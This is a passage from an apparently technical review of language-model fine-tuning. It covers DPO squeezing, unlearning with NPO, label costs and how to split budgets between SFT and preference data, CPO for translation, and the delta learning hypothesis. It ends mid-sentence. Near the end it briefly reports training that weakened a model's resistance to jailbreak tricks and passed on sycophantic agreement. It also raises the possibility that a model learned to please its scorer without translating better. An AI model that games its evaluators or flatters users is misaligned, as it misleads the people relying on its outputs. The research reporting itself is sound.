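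Other remedies weaken or redirect the downward push. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* traces the problem to directions in which the loss curves steeply and updates from rejected answers grow fastest, so it uses an optimisation method that favours flatter regions. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that write text about images, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected outputs to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO's own factor should already remove the push from these pairs, but the paper argues that it often leaves too much, so it reduces their weight further.

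Squeezing also occurs outside DPO. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Probability gradually concentrates on the most likely tokens and the outputs become less varied. This hinders GRPO, which has to discover good answers by trying different ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's framework to GRPO and defines a score for each token that can identify harmful tokens before the model's parameters are updated.

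### Negative examples on their own

Training on bad outputs alone removes the upward push altogether. The main use for this is unlearning, where developers want a model to lose something it has memorised, such as private data or a copyrighted book. The obvious method is gradient ascent, which is SFT with the sign reversed. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

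over the texts to forget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The aim is to match a model that never saw the deleted biographies. Gradient ascent moved towards that target very briefly, then away from it, while performance on everything else dropped quickly to zero. The model ended up writing gibberish.

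The reason is that this loss has no minimum, because a log-probability can fall without limit. In the three-output model, each step of gradient ascent on C subtracts one minus C's probability from its logit, so the step still subtracts almost 1 when C's probability is close to 0. In a language model, these endless steps also keep changing the parameters that every other output depends on.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, is the DPO loss without the chosen output. With $\rho$ again for the factor by which training has changed the probability of the unwanted output, the loss is

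$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\big(1+\rho^{\beta}\big)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. The multiplier starts at 1 and, when β is 1, falls to 0.02 by the time the unwanted output is a hundred times less probable than it was at the start. A smaller β makes the multiplier fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. KTO's loss for undesirable outputs levels off similarly, as does the unlikelihood training loss, which is $-\log(1-p)$ for an unwanted token of probability $p$.

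On TOFU, earlier methods struggled to make models forget 10% of the data. Zhang and colleagues report that methods based on NPO were the first to give reasonable results for 50% or more, and that their outputs were more sensible. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also credits the lower bound with making unlearning more stable. But for any single text, NPO changes only the size of the gradient ascent update and not its direction, so nothing in the loss determines what the model should write instead. The version of NPO with the best results on TOFU added ordinary SFT on the data that the model was supposed to keep.

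## What do demonstrations and comparisons cost, and how should a budget be divided?

If comparing outputs is easier than writing them, the same money should buy more comparisons than demonstrations. The few published prices support this only weakly.

### What a label costs

For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues use prices of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration, from Kiela and colleagues (2021), and $0.67 per comparison, from Lee and colleagues (2024), who used Google Cloud's annotation service. For machine work, they report their own costs for labelling school maths problems with OpenAI's GPT-4o in February 2025.

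| Annotator | One demonstration | One comparison | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | 2.1 |

With GPT-4o, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues put the human ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, but dividing the human prices gives a range of 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, so a comparison could cost more than a demonstration. The human prices also aren't directly comparable, because Kiela and colleagues' estimate was for benchmarks, and Raghavendra and colleagues use it elsewhere as the cost of human annotation in general.

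These prices leave out several costs, including the cost of generating the outputs to be compared. For the maths pairs, Raghavendra and colleagues sampled answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after fine-tuning it on 1,000 demonstrations, so even their pure preference data depended on demonstrations. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 1 to 5 using a prompt that contained the correct answer, so the scoring also required a correct answer to each problem.

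Expert time is another gap in the evidence. Most people can compare two summaries of a Reddit post, but comparing two proofs may require much of the work of writing one. The speed at which contractors compared short clips of backflips doesn't show how long it takes to compare long texts. Annotators also disagree on roughly a quarter of comparisons, so a developer who wants reliable labels may have to pay more than one annotator to judge each pair.

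Training costs little compared with human labels. Wang and colleagues estimate that it costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per example, depending on the model's size and the method. But the top of that range is more than a quarter of the price of a comparison labelled by GPT-4o, so the cost of training is not negligible when a machine does the labelling.

How to divide a budget depends on how much each type of label improves the model, as well as what it costs. A demonstration gives the model every token of a good answer, while a comparison records a single choice between two answers. Researchers have to train models on different mixtures of the two to find out which is worth more.

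### Splitting a fixed number of examples

Raghavendra and colleagues did this in over 1,000 fine-tuning runs. For most of the study they measured the budget in examples, in effect assuming that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. Budgets ran from 100 to 20,000 examples. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget for SFT, then the rest for DPO. For example, with a budget of 10,000 examples and a 25% share for SFT, they trained a model on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 preference pairs.

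The researchers mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with smaller versions as a check. They trained and tested the models separately on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers against reference texts, and the other two tasks had automatic scores. No prompt appeared in both the SFT and the DPO data, because reusing prompts had reduced the gains in early experiments.

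Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained a larger share of preference pairs, often three for every demonstration. Replacing DPO with KTO produced similar patterns.

On three of the four tasks (all but instruction following), 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did as well as 20,000 examples with a 75% share. The smaller dataset contains 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs, while the larger one contains 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs, so the larger dataset did no better despite having more of both. This mainly shows that demonstrations become less useful after the first thousand or so, or perhaps that too much SFT makes the DPO stage less effective. It does not show that pairs make a budget go four times as far. In maths, repetition may also play a part. The demonstrations use problems from GSM8K, a collection of school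 maths questions with about 7,500 training problems, so 15,000 demonstrations must include several solutions to the same problem.

The two kinds of label also differed in more than price. In maths, GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations, whereas the pairs contained answers from the much weaker Llama model, so changing the split also changed whose answers the model learned from. In the helpfulness task, both kinds of label came from the same ratings, so nobody spent time writing demonstrations. The demonstration was the top-rated response to a prompt, and the pair consisted of the top-rated and bottom-rated responses. Raghavendra and colleagues note that in maths even the best mixture improved only modestly on SFT alone.

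### Why pairs alone fail at mathematics

Dropping SFT entirely in favour of more pairs didn't work. When DPO was applied directly to the base model, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model got better at summaries and instruction following once it had enough pairs, but its maths improved only modestly. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

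To see how much SFT was needed, they kept the budget at 10,000 examples and used 1,000, 100 or none of them for SFT. They report that using under 10% of the budget for SFT improved results on maths benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%, while instruction following improved more gradually.

The length of the answers suggests what went wrong. Solutions in the training data averaged 457 characters, and the base model's answers averaged 289. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, the average rose to 568, and many answers rambled. One problem was to find the price of a pair of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels together. The base model gave a wrong price and no working. The model trained only on pairs wrote numbered lines, as it should, but repeated the same meaningless sum from the fourth line on. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations set out the steps correctly but subtracted the $5 instead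 of adding it. Only the model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 pairs got the right answer, $104. This is a single example chosen for illustration, but it fits the averages.

Raghavendra and colleagues lowered β to test whether DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model was to blame. Maths scores rose slightly, which supports that explanation, but the effect was small enough to suggest other causes too.

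One likely cause is that both answers in a maths pair came from a model that had already learned the step-by-step format. DPO learns only from the difference between the two answers, so it learns almost nothing about the format when both follow it. SFT raises the probability of every token in a demonstration, including the ones that make up the format. Some pairs must have differed in format, because the scoring rewarded good formatting, but probably only a minority did. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also ten times smaller for DPO than for SFT. Small steps are common in DPO, but they mean that 10,000 pairs change a base model much less than 10,000 demonstrations do.

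### How much the exact split matters

Wang and colleagues studied the same problem in 2026, asking how far a developer can stray from the best split before it matters. They used the same five SFT shares and four tasks, with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. After SFT, they trained the models with either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of a model's own answers to the same prompt.

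In this study the model wrote four answers to each prompt, and each answer $i$ received a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a clipping rule keeps each update small. If one of four maths answers is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer's advantage is about 1.7 and each wrong answer's is about −0.6. If all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so GRPO also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

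A GRPO label is anything that can be used to score answers, such as the known solution to a maths problem. For three of the four tasks, Wang and colleagues used the evaluation metric as the reward, so GRPO, unlike SFT, trained directly on what the test measured.

Instead of looking for one best split, they looked for all the splits that come close to it. If $P(s)$ is the model's performance when SFT receives a share $s$ of the budget, the near-optimal region for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

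$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, s : P(s) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{s'} P(s') \,\Big\}$$

If the best split reaches 70% accuracy, a tolerance of 10% includes every split that reaches at least 63%. The width of the region is the distance between the smallest and largest shares that qualify. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B trained with DPO, a 10% tolerance gave widths of 55 to 75% of the whole range on most tasks, so over half of all possible splits came within a tenth of the best score.

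This is consistent with the earlier finding that SFT wins on small budgets, because the main analysis excludes budgets below 5,000 examples, where the results were noisy. When Wang and colleagues included budgets from 1,000 upwards, the same trends appeared but were weaker, especially in instruction following. They tested only five ways to split the budget, but on two tasks the pattern held when they added four intermediate splits, and also when they repeated the tasks with three random seeds.

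A 10% tolerance is generous, though. On the helpfulness task, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before fine-tuning and about 2.3 after. Ten per cent below 2.3 is 2.07, so a split could deliver less than a quarter of the available improvement and still count as near-optimal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that every split looks good when training barely helps.

The metrics may also hide differences. All of them are automatic, and the one for summaries, ROUGE-L, measures how much of a summary's wording matches a human-written reference in the same order. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred their best model's summaries to the human-written ones. ROUGE-L could miss that kind of improvement because it rewards similarity to the human text.

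The region of acceptable splits also tends to widen as models grow, partly because the tolerance is a percentage of each model's best score. A 10% tolerance allows a shortfall of four points if the best score is 40%, and eight if it is 80%. To check whether larger models are also less sensitive to the split, Wang and colleagues gave every model in a family the same margin in points, derived from the smallest model's best score. The widening mostly remained for the Qwen models but disappeared for Llama in maths, where the 8-billion-parameter model had only one acceptable split however far they raised the tolerance. They argue that a margin taken from a weak model is too strict for a strong one. That may be so, but the result also means that a poor split lowered the larger model's score by more points than the margin allowed.

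A sensible guess can still miss the near-optimal region, even when that region is wide. Wang and colleagues compared the obvious guess, spending half the budget on each kind of label, with a split chosen from experiments on the smallest model in the family. They measured how often each fell in the near-optimal region of the larger models.

| Model family and task | Half and half, 5% tolerance | Small-model choice, 5% tolerance | Half and half, 10% tolerance | Small-model choice, 10% tolerance |
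|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 20% | 95% | 70% | 100% |
| Llama, instruction following | 40% | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

They recommend testing the five shares on the smallest model at the full target budget, then using the midpoint of the near-optimal range for the larger model. They estimate that five such runs on a model with 1 billion parameters cost about $2 in computing time.

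The estimate leaves out the cost of the labels. To test both pure SFT and pure DPO at a budget of 10,000 examples, a developer needs 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 pairs, which is twice what the budget can buy at equal prices. Testing only the three mixed splits in between still takes 7,500 of each. Wang and colleagues note that their budget ignores the cost of the search. Their procedure makes sense for a developer who already has a similar public dataset to practise on, but much less sense for one who is still deciding what to buy, which is the situation the budget question describes.

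### When the two labels have different prices

When demonstrations and pairs have different prices, the split of the money differs from the split of the examples. At $0.002 per demonstration and $0.001 per pair, roughly what GPT-4o cost, $10 buys 5,000 demonstrations or 10,000 pairs. Spending a quarter of the $10 on SFT and the rest on pairs buys 1,250 demonstrations and 7,500 pairs. That is six pairs per demonstration, compared with three if the prices were equal.

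Raghavendra and colleagues simulated demonstration prices ranging from one-fifth to ten times the price of a comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B on maths and instruction following. Spending heavily on SFT made sense only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a comparison. Otherwise, they advise buying some demonstrations first and then spending most of the money on comparisons.

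Wang and colleagues varied the cost of a demonstration from one to ten times that of a comparison. As demonstrations became more expensive, the range of near-optimal budget splits generally widened, so the exact split mattered less. They left out the option of spending nothing on SFT because it consistently did worse.

The freedom to choose almost any split seems to depend on pairs using little of the budget. Wang and colleagues also measured the budget in computing time instead of money. DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT, so they repeated the Llama maths experiment with each pair using twice as much of the budget as a demonstration. At a 10% tolerance, the width of the near-optimal region fell to zero for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6% for the 3-billion one and 25% for the 8-billion one. Published human prices don't rule out that a comparison costs more than a demonstration,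 so a developer who pays people can't assume that almost any split will work.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives a formal rule for when comparisons are worth buying. The goal is to estimate a statistic as precisely as possible on a fixed budget, not to train a generative model. In one example, the statistic is how strongly hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" are associated with politeness in online requests. Two AI models predict every request's politeness score for free. The researcher can then pay 1 unit to learn which prediction is closer to the true score, or $c$ units to learn the true score itself, which also reveals which prediction was closer.

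They prove that the estimate needs some true scores unless the comparisons already contain everything the scores would add. Otherwise, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of requests with a true score approaches zero. A comparison shows which of two guesses is closer, but not how far off they both are.

Their second result, for a researcher who chooses requests at random, is that the best plan includes comparisons whenever

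$$c > \frac{I_{\text{score}}}{I_{\text{comparison}}}$$

where each $I$ is the information that one kind of label adds to the free guesses. If a comparison adds a fifth as much information as a true score, it is worth buying once a true score costs more than five times as much. The threshold can't be lower than 1 because a true score always reveals the comparison as well.

Dong and colleagues tested ratios from 5 to 20 in simulations and from 20 to 200 on the politeness data. Mixing the two kinds of label gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true scores. However, they calculated the comparisons from the human scores, so the comparisons included no cases where an annotator picked the wrong guess.

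Those ratios are far above the 0.75 to 1.5 implied by the prices of human labels for language models. Under this rule, at a ratio of 1.5, a comparison is worth buying only if it adds more than two-thirds as much information as a true label. The rule applies only loosely to fine-tuning because a demonstration, unlike a true score, doesn't show which of two model outputs an annotator would prefer. A comparison can therefore add information that no number of demonstrations contains.

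### Choosing which outputs to compare

A developer can also get more out of a fixed number of comparisons by choosing the outputs carefully. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, have the model write up to 128 answers to each instruction, and a program then selects two for the annotator to compare. The program looks for the pair $y_1, y_2$ with the highest value of

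$$q(y_1) + q(y_2) - \lambda\, u(y_1, y_2)$$

Here $u$ is the similarity in meaning between two answers, as measured by a separate language model, and $q$ is an answer's average similarity to all the others. In translation and summarisation, outputs that resemble most of the alternatives tend to be good, so $q$ is a free estimate of quality. The last term favours pairs whose two answers differ, and λ sets its weight.

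The main alternative is to label all the answers to an instruction and pair the best with the worst. This gives a clear contrast, but labelling eight answers per instruction instead of two means the same budget covers only a quarter as many instructions.

Jinnai and Honda compared the approaches by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on three public datasets. The figures are the percentage of comparisons the DPO model won against the SFT model it started from. The first four rows use the same number of labels, and λ is 1.

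| Outputs that receive labels | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 57.1 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| Four each, for half the instructions | 58.2 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Eight each, for a quarter of the instructions | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| Two chosen from 128 | 60.3 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| All 128 (64 times the labels) | 67.3 | 64.9 | 72.4 |

Careful selection helped on general instructions and on harmlessness, where it came within a point of labelling everything. On helpfulness, labelling eight answers each for fewer instructions worked better. When λ was set to zero, the program picked typical answers regardless of how much they differed, and the AlpacaFarm result fell to 55.3, below random selection. Two typical answers are usually similar, so a model learns little from a comparison between them.

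These experiments used reward models instead of people, with one supplying the labels and another deciding the wins in the table. When a third reward model was the judge, the method's advantage over random selection shrank to 1.4 points on AlpacaFarm, and on helpfulness it did 1.2 points worse than random selection. The method also needs more computing time to save labels, since the model writes 128 answers for every two that an annotator reads. The extra computing is worthwhile when a comparison costs 67 cents, but may not be when it costs a tenth of a cent.

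## How good must the labelled examples be?

SFT trains a model to imitate its demonstrations, so demonstrations that are worse than what the model would produce on its own make it worse. The outputs in preference pairs should not need to be as good, because DPO learns from the difference between them. Both can be poor as long as the better one is labelled as preferred. Experiments mostly support this, but the preferred output can't be arbitrarily bad, and the two outputs have to differ in the way the developer wants the model to learn.

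### The limits of imitation

In 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the best-known case for quality over quantity. They fine-tuned LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, on only 1,000 carefully selected demonstrations, with no preference training. In 43% of comparisons, people rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's. The researchers concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and mainly learns a style of answering from fine-tuning.

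Later work fits this conclusion for style but not for difficult skills. In the budget experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues, 1,000 demonstrations were enough to teach a model to set out its working in maths, but not to get the answers right. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think on about 2.3 million demonstrations, many of them long solutions to maths and programming problems. In smaller trials, nearly every source of examples improved at least one benchmark. They also filtered for quality, running tests on much of the code and discarding solutions that failed.

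Careful selection doesn't help if the best available examples are worse than the model's own output. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, looked for this problem in machine translation by comparing the professional human translations in FLORES-200, a public dataset, with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, their own 13-billion-parameter model. Two scoring models rated each translation against the source sentence. For translation into English, ALMA's version beat the human one 73% of the time according to one scorer and 60% according to the other. For translation out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%.

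The gap between the two directions probably arises because FLORES-200's sentences were written in English and then translated into the other languages. When a model translates into English, the human "reference" is therefore the original sentence, and it is marked down for any mistake the translator made. One English sentence in the paper refers to "Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where the CEP is Haiti's electoral council. In the Chinese version, Martelly has been selected for the council for the fifth time. GPT-4 translates the Chinese faithfully, so the original English looks like the worse translation. The human writing was less flawed than the scores suggest, but a model trained on such sentence pairs still learns to mistranslate.

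Xu and colleagues turned the three versions of each sentence into a preference pair. The version with the highest score became the chosen output and the one with the lowest score the rejected output, for about 2,000 sentences in each of ten translation directions. Their loss, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) + \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\Big]$$

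The first part of the loss is the DPO loss without the reference model, which saves memory and time. The second is ordinary SFT on the chosen output. Translation researchers still use the combined loss, for example in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026).

All the methods in this table started from ALMA and used the same data. The numbers are average scores from XCOMET, one of the two scoring models.

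| Training | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.74 | 92.76 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 88.40 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 86.58 | 92.25 |
| CPO | 89.11 | 94.05 |

For translation into English, training on better examples alone produced about 70% of CPO's gain. For translation out of English, where ALMA had less to learn from the chosen translations, SFT on them did slight harm, while CPO still helped. But DPO, which also uses the rejected translations, did worse than no further training. Xu and colleagues found that removing either part of the CPO loss hurt performance and that adding an SFT term to DPO brought large gains, so the contrast with rejected translations helped only when the model was also trained directly on the chosen ones.

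The same scorers selected the data and evaluated the results, so the model could have learned to get higher scores without translating better. As a check, four bilingual speakers rated translations of 400 Chinese sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16, and 40% of the comparisons were ties.

The rejected translations also had to be reasonably good. When the researchers replaced them with copies of the chosen translations with words randomly deleted and swapped, the XCOMET score for translation out of English fell from 94.05 to 92.80, close to ALMA's starting score. A competent translation model rarely makes such errors, so training it to avoid them helps little.

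### Learning from two weak answers

CPO's chosen outputs were often better than the model's own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can also improve when both outputs in a pair are worse than its own. The hypothesis is that the difference in quality between the two outputs (the delta) can be enough to improve the model.

They filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from older and weaker models, removing every answer from a model whose rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, was close to or above that of Llama 3.2 3B. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by SFT on the chosen answers or by DPO on the pairs.

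Another experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on chosen answers it had written itself and rejected answers written by a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The chosen answers were therefore never better than what the model could already write. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills.

| Model and source of the answers | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO | DPO, labels reversed |
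|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, older models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, older models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, itself over its sibling | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

SFT made the model worse every time, and it can also make a strong image generator worse. DPO improved the model every time, but the gains were only 0.4 to 1.2 points, much smaller than the drop from SFT on the older models' answers. Some of that drop may come from larger training steps, because the lowest learning rate for SFT in those experiments was higher than the highest for DPO. Reversing the labels is a more convincing control than SFT. It kept the same texts and the same loss but lowered the score, so the gain from DPO depended on which answer the model learned to prefer.

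### From three bold headings to eighty-one

Benchmark averages mix many skills, so Geng and colleagues also tried a measure they could control exactly, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They asked Llama 3.2 3B to write answers with a set number of headings and used about 16,000 of these answers in each training run. After training, they asked for bold sections without specifying how many.

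| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

For a model that already writes six headings per answer, an answer with three is a bad example, and SFT on such answers lowered the count. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81, although no answer in the training data had more than three. This is a large improvement by the researchers' definition, in which more headings are always better, but the result is useless to a reader because the model puts nearly every word in bold in the printed sample.

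The pairs ranked three headings above two, which is consistent both with more headings always being better and with three being the ideal number. DPO can keep lowering its loss by pushing the model towards more headings. SFT trains the model to reproduce its examples, which usually keeps it near them, though the result for nine headings shows that SFT can overshoot too.

Overshooting matters most for features that are good only in moderation, such as length, formatting or politeness, and isn't a problem for correctness. If the better answers in a dataset tend to be a little longer, preference training may make the model's answers much more long-winded than any in the dataset. A developer can limit this by including pairs in which the excessive answer loses, or by stopping training early.

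### A cheap recipe for preference data

The most practical result concerns Tülu 3, an open fine-tuning recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Its preference data contain answers from large models to 271,000 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but dropped the large models and the judge. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answers are usually better. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

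The starting model averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. DPO raised this to 63.4 with the cheap pairs and 63.0 with the original Tülu 3 data. Both figures are the best of several random seeds, so the 0.4 difference means little, but the cheap data clearly did as well. The result was similar for another starting model, OLMo 2 7B, which reached 55.0 with the cheap pairs and 54.8 with its developers' own preference data.

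Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, averages 57.5, about the same as the starting model, but it scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the starting model scores 31.2. The starting model's rise to 42.6 on MATH after training therefore isn't evidence that a model can surpass the one that wrote its chosen answers. A dataset with Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the chosen model and the 0.5B version as the rejected one gives a cleaner test. The chosen model scores 66.2 on GSM8K, yet training on this dataset raised the starting model's score from 76.0 to 79.8. The starting model's average over all benchmarks also rose from 57.2 to 59.3, although the chosen model averages only 45.8.

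To find out what makes a preference pair useful, Geng and colleagues then trained the same starting model on answers from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always treating the larger model's answer as the preferred one. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

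The quality of the chosen answers also mattered up to the starting model's level, beyond which further improvements made little difference. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model gave smaller gains than their gap over the rejected answers would predict, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this model was too far below the starting model. SFT helped only with answers from models stronger than the starting model, and even SFT on answers from the 72B model helped less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. That comparison is a little unfair to SFT, because the starting model had already learned from demonstrations by people and GPT-4o.

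Training did harm when the 72B model's answers were chosen over those of the 32B or the 14B model. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable during training, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. The rejected answers were much better than those of the model being trained, so making them less probable probably taught it to avoid good writing. A correct label isn't enough when the developer would be happy for the model to give the rejected answer.

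Ettinger and colleagues adopted the method for Olmo 3 Think. Their main evidence is a comparison with SFT, since further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. They instead used that kind of output as the chosen answers for DPO, with answers by Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones, on 200,000 prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on 11 of 17 measures. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a school maths competition, rose from 57.6 to 62.7, but its score on IFEval, which tests precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, they combined these pairs with pairs drawn from many models and judged by a language model, and they report that both kinds helped. These results show that preference pairs can help when further SFT does not, but they don't show that weak chosen answers are enough, because Qwen3 32B is a strong model.

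### Why a weak pair can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. The student is a vector $\theta_0$ that sorts inputs into two classes, and an ideal vector $\theta^*$ makes no mistakes. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a classifier's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. A student at 36 degrees classifies 80% of inputs correctly, while teachers at 54 and 72 degrees classify 70% and 60% correctly.

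For each input, the student learns to prefer the label from the better teacher, $\theta_c$, to the one from the worse teacher, $\theta_r$. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Whether this helps depends on the vector's component along $\theta^*$, which is cos 54° − cos 72°, or about 0.28. This component is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however inaccurate both are.

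The rest of the vector consists of the teachers' errors, which do the most harm when they point in the same direction as the student's own errors. They rarely do, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. With the accuracies above, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

The proof concerns the direction of learning, and the gain can be tiny. If the errors are exactly at right angles, a short calculation shows that the student in this example can reach at most 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along the difference vector, which is right only 57% of the time, less often than either teacher. Geng and colleagues also note that training has a best length. Their theorem explains how weak pairs can help, but a six-point gain on Tülu 3 needs further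 explanation, such as the chosen model being stronger in some areas.

### When the two models differ in the wrong way

With this recipe, a model learns whatever separates the two models, including their faults. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B version. When the Tülu model was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers, its average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7, although training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), whose experiments include delta-learning data, reports that a habit of agreeing with users can pass to a model in this way even when the data are neutral.

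Style is a more general problem. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. If a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's answers have it, then someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

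For example, if the chosen model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the rejected model 30% of the time, the guess is right for 75% of the pairs. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower this accuracy. DPO can reduce its loss by training the model to write bullet points, as it did with bold headings. If the answers come from many models and the judge chooses only on quality, bullet points appear in both chosen and rejected answers, and their effect mostly cancels out.

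Curci and colleagues tested the recipe on OLMo 2 1B. Training on the developers' own preference data, which came from many models and was judged by a language model, raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. When the researchers kept the prompts but generated each dataset with only two models, the average fell by 0.14 points. Six other models also did worse with pairs from two models than with the original data, and about half of them scored lower than before training. For most of them, adding more models to the pool recovered part of the loss, even though the researchers still assumed that the larger model in each pair gave the better response.

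This conflicts with the results for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 7B, where two models were enough. The studies used different starting models, pairs and benchmarks, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters. Until this is settled, the two-model recipe is promising enough to test on a small scale but isn't a safe default.

### Does the chosen output matter most?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They started from the same Tülu model as Geng and colleagues and used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. They then varied the quality of either the preferred or the rejected answer while holding the other fixed. The scores below are for models trained on UltraFeedback prompts and tested on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general helpfulness and corrects for length. The starting model scores 12.7.

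| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

When the best answer was the chosen one, varying the rejected answer made a difference of only about three points, while improving the chosen answer made a difference of more than ten. A better chosen answer also widens the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Raising the quality of the chosen answers at a nearly constant gap added between 7.1 and 8.7 points, compared with between 0.8 and 1.4 for widening the gap with exactly the same chosen answers.

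Their theory explains why. Suppose that the chosen outputs come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

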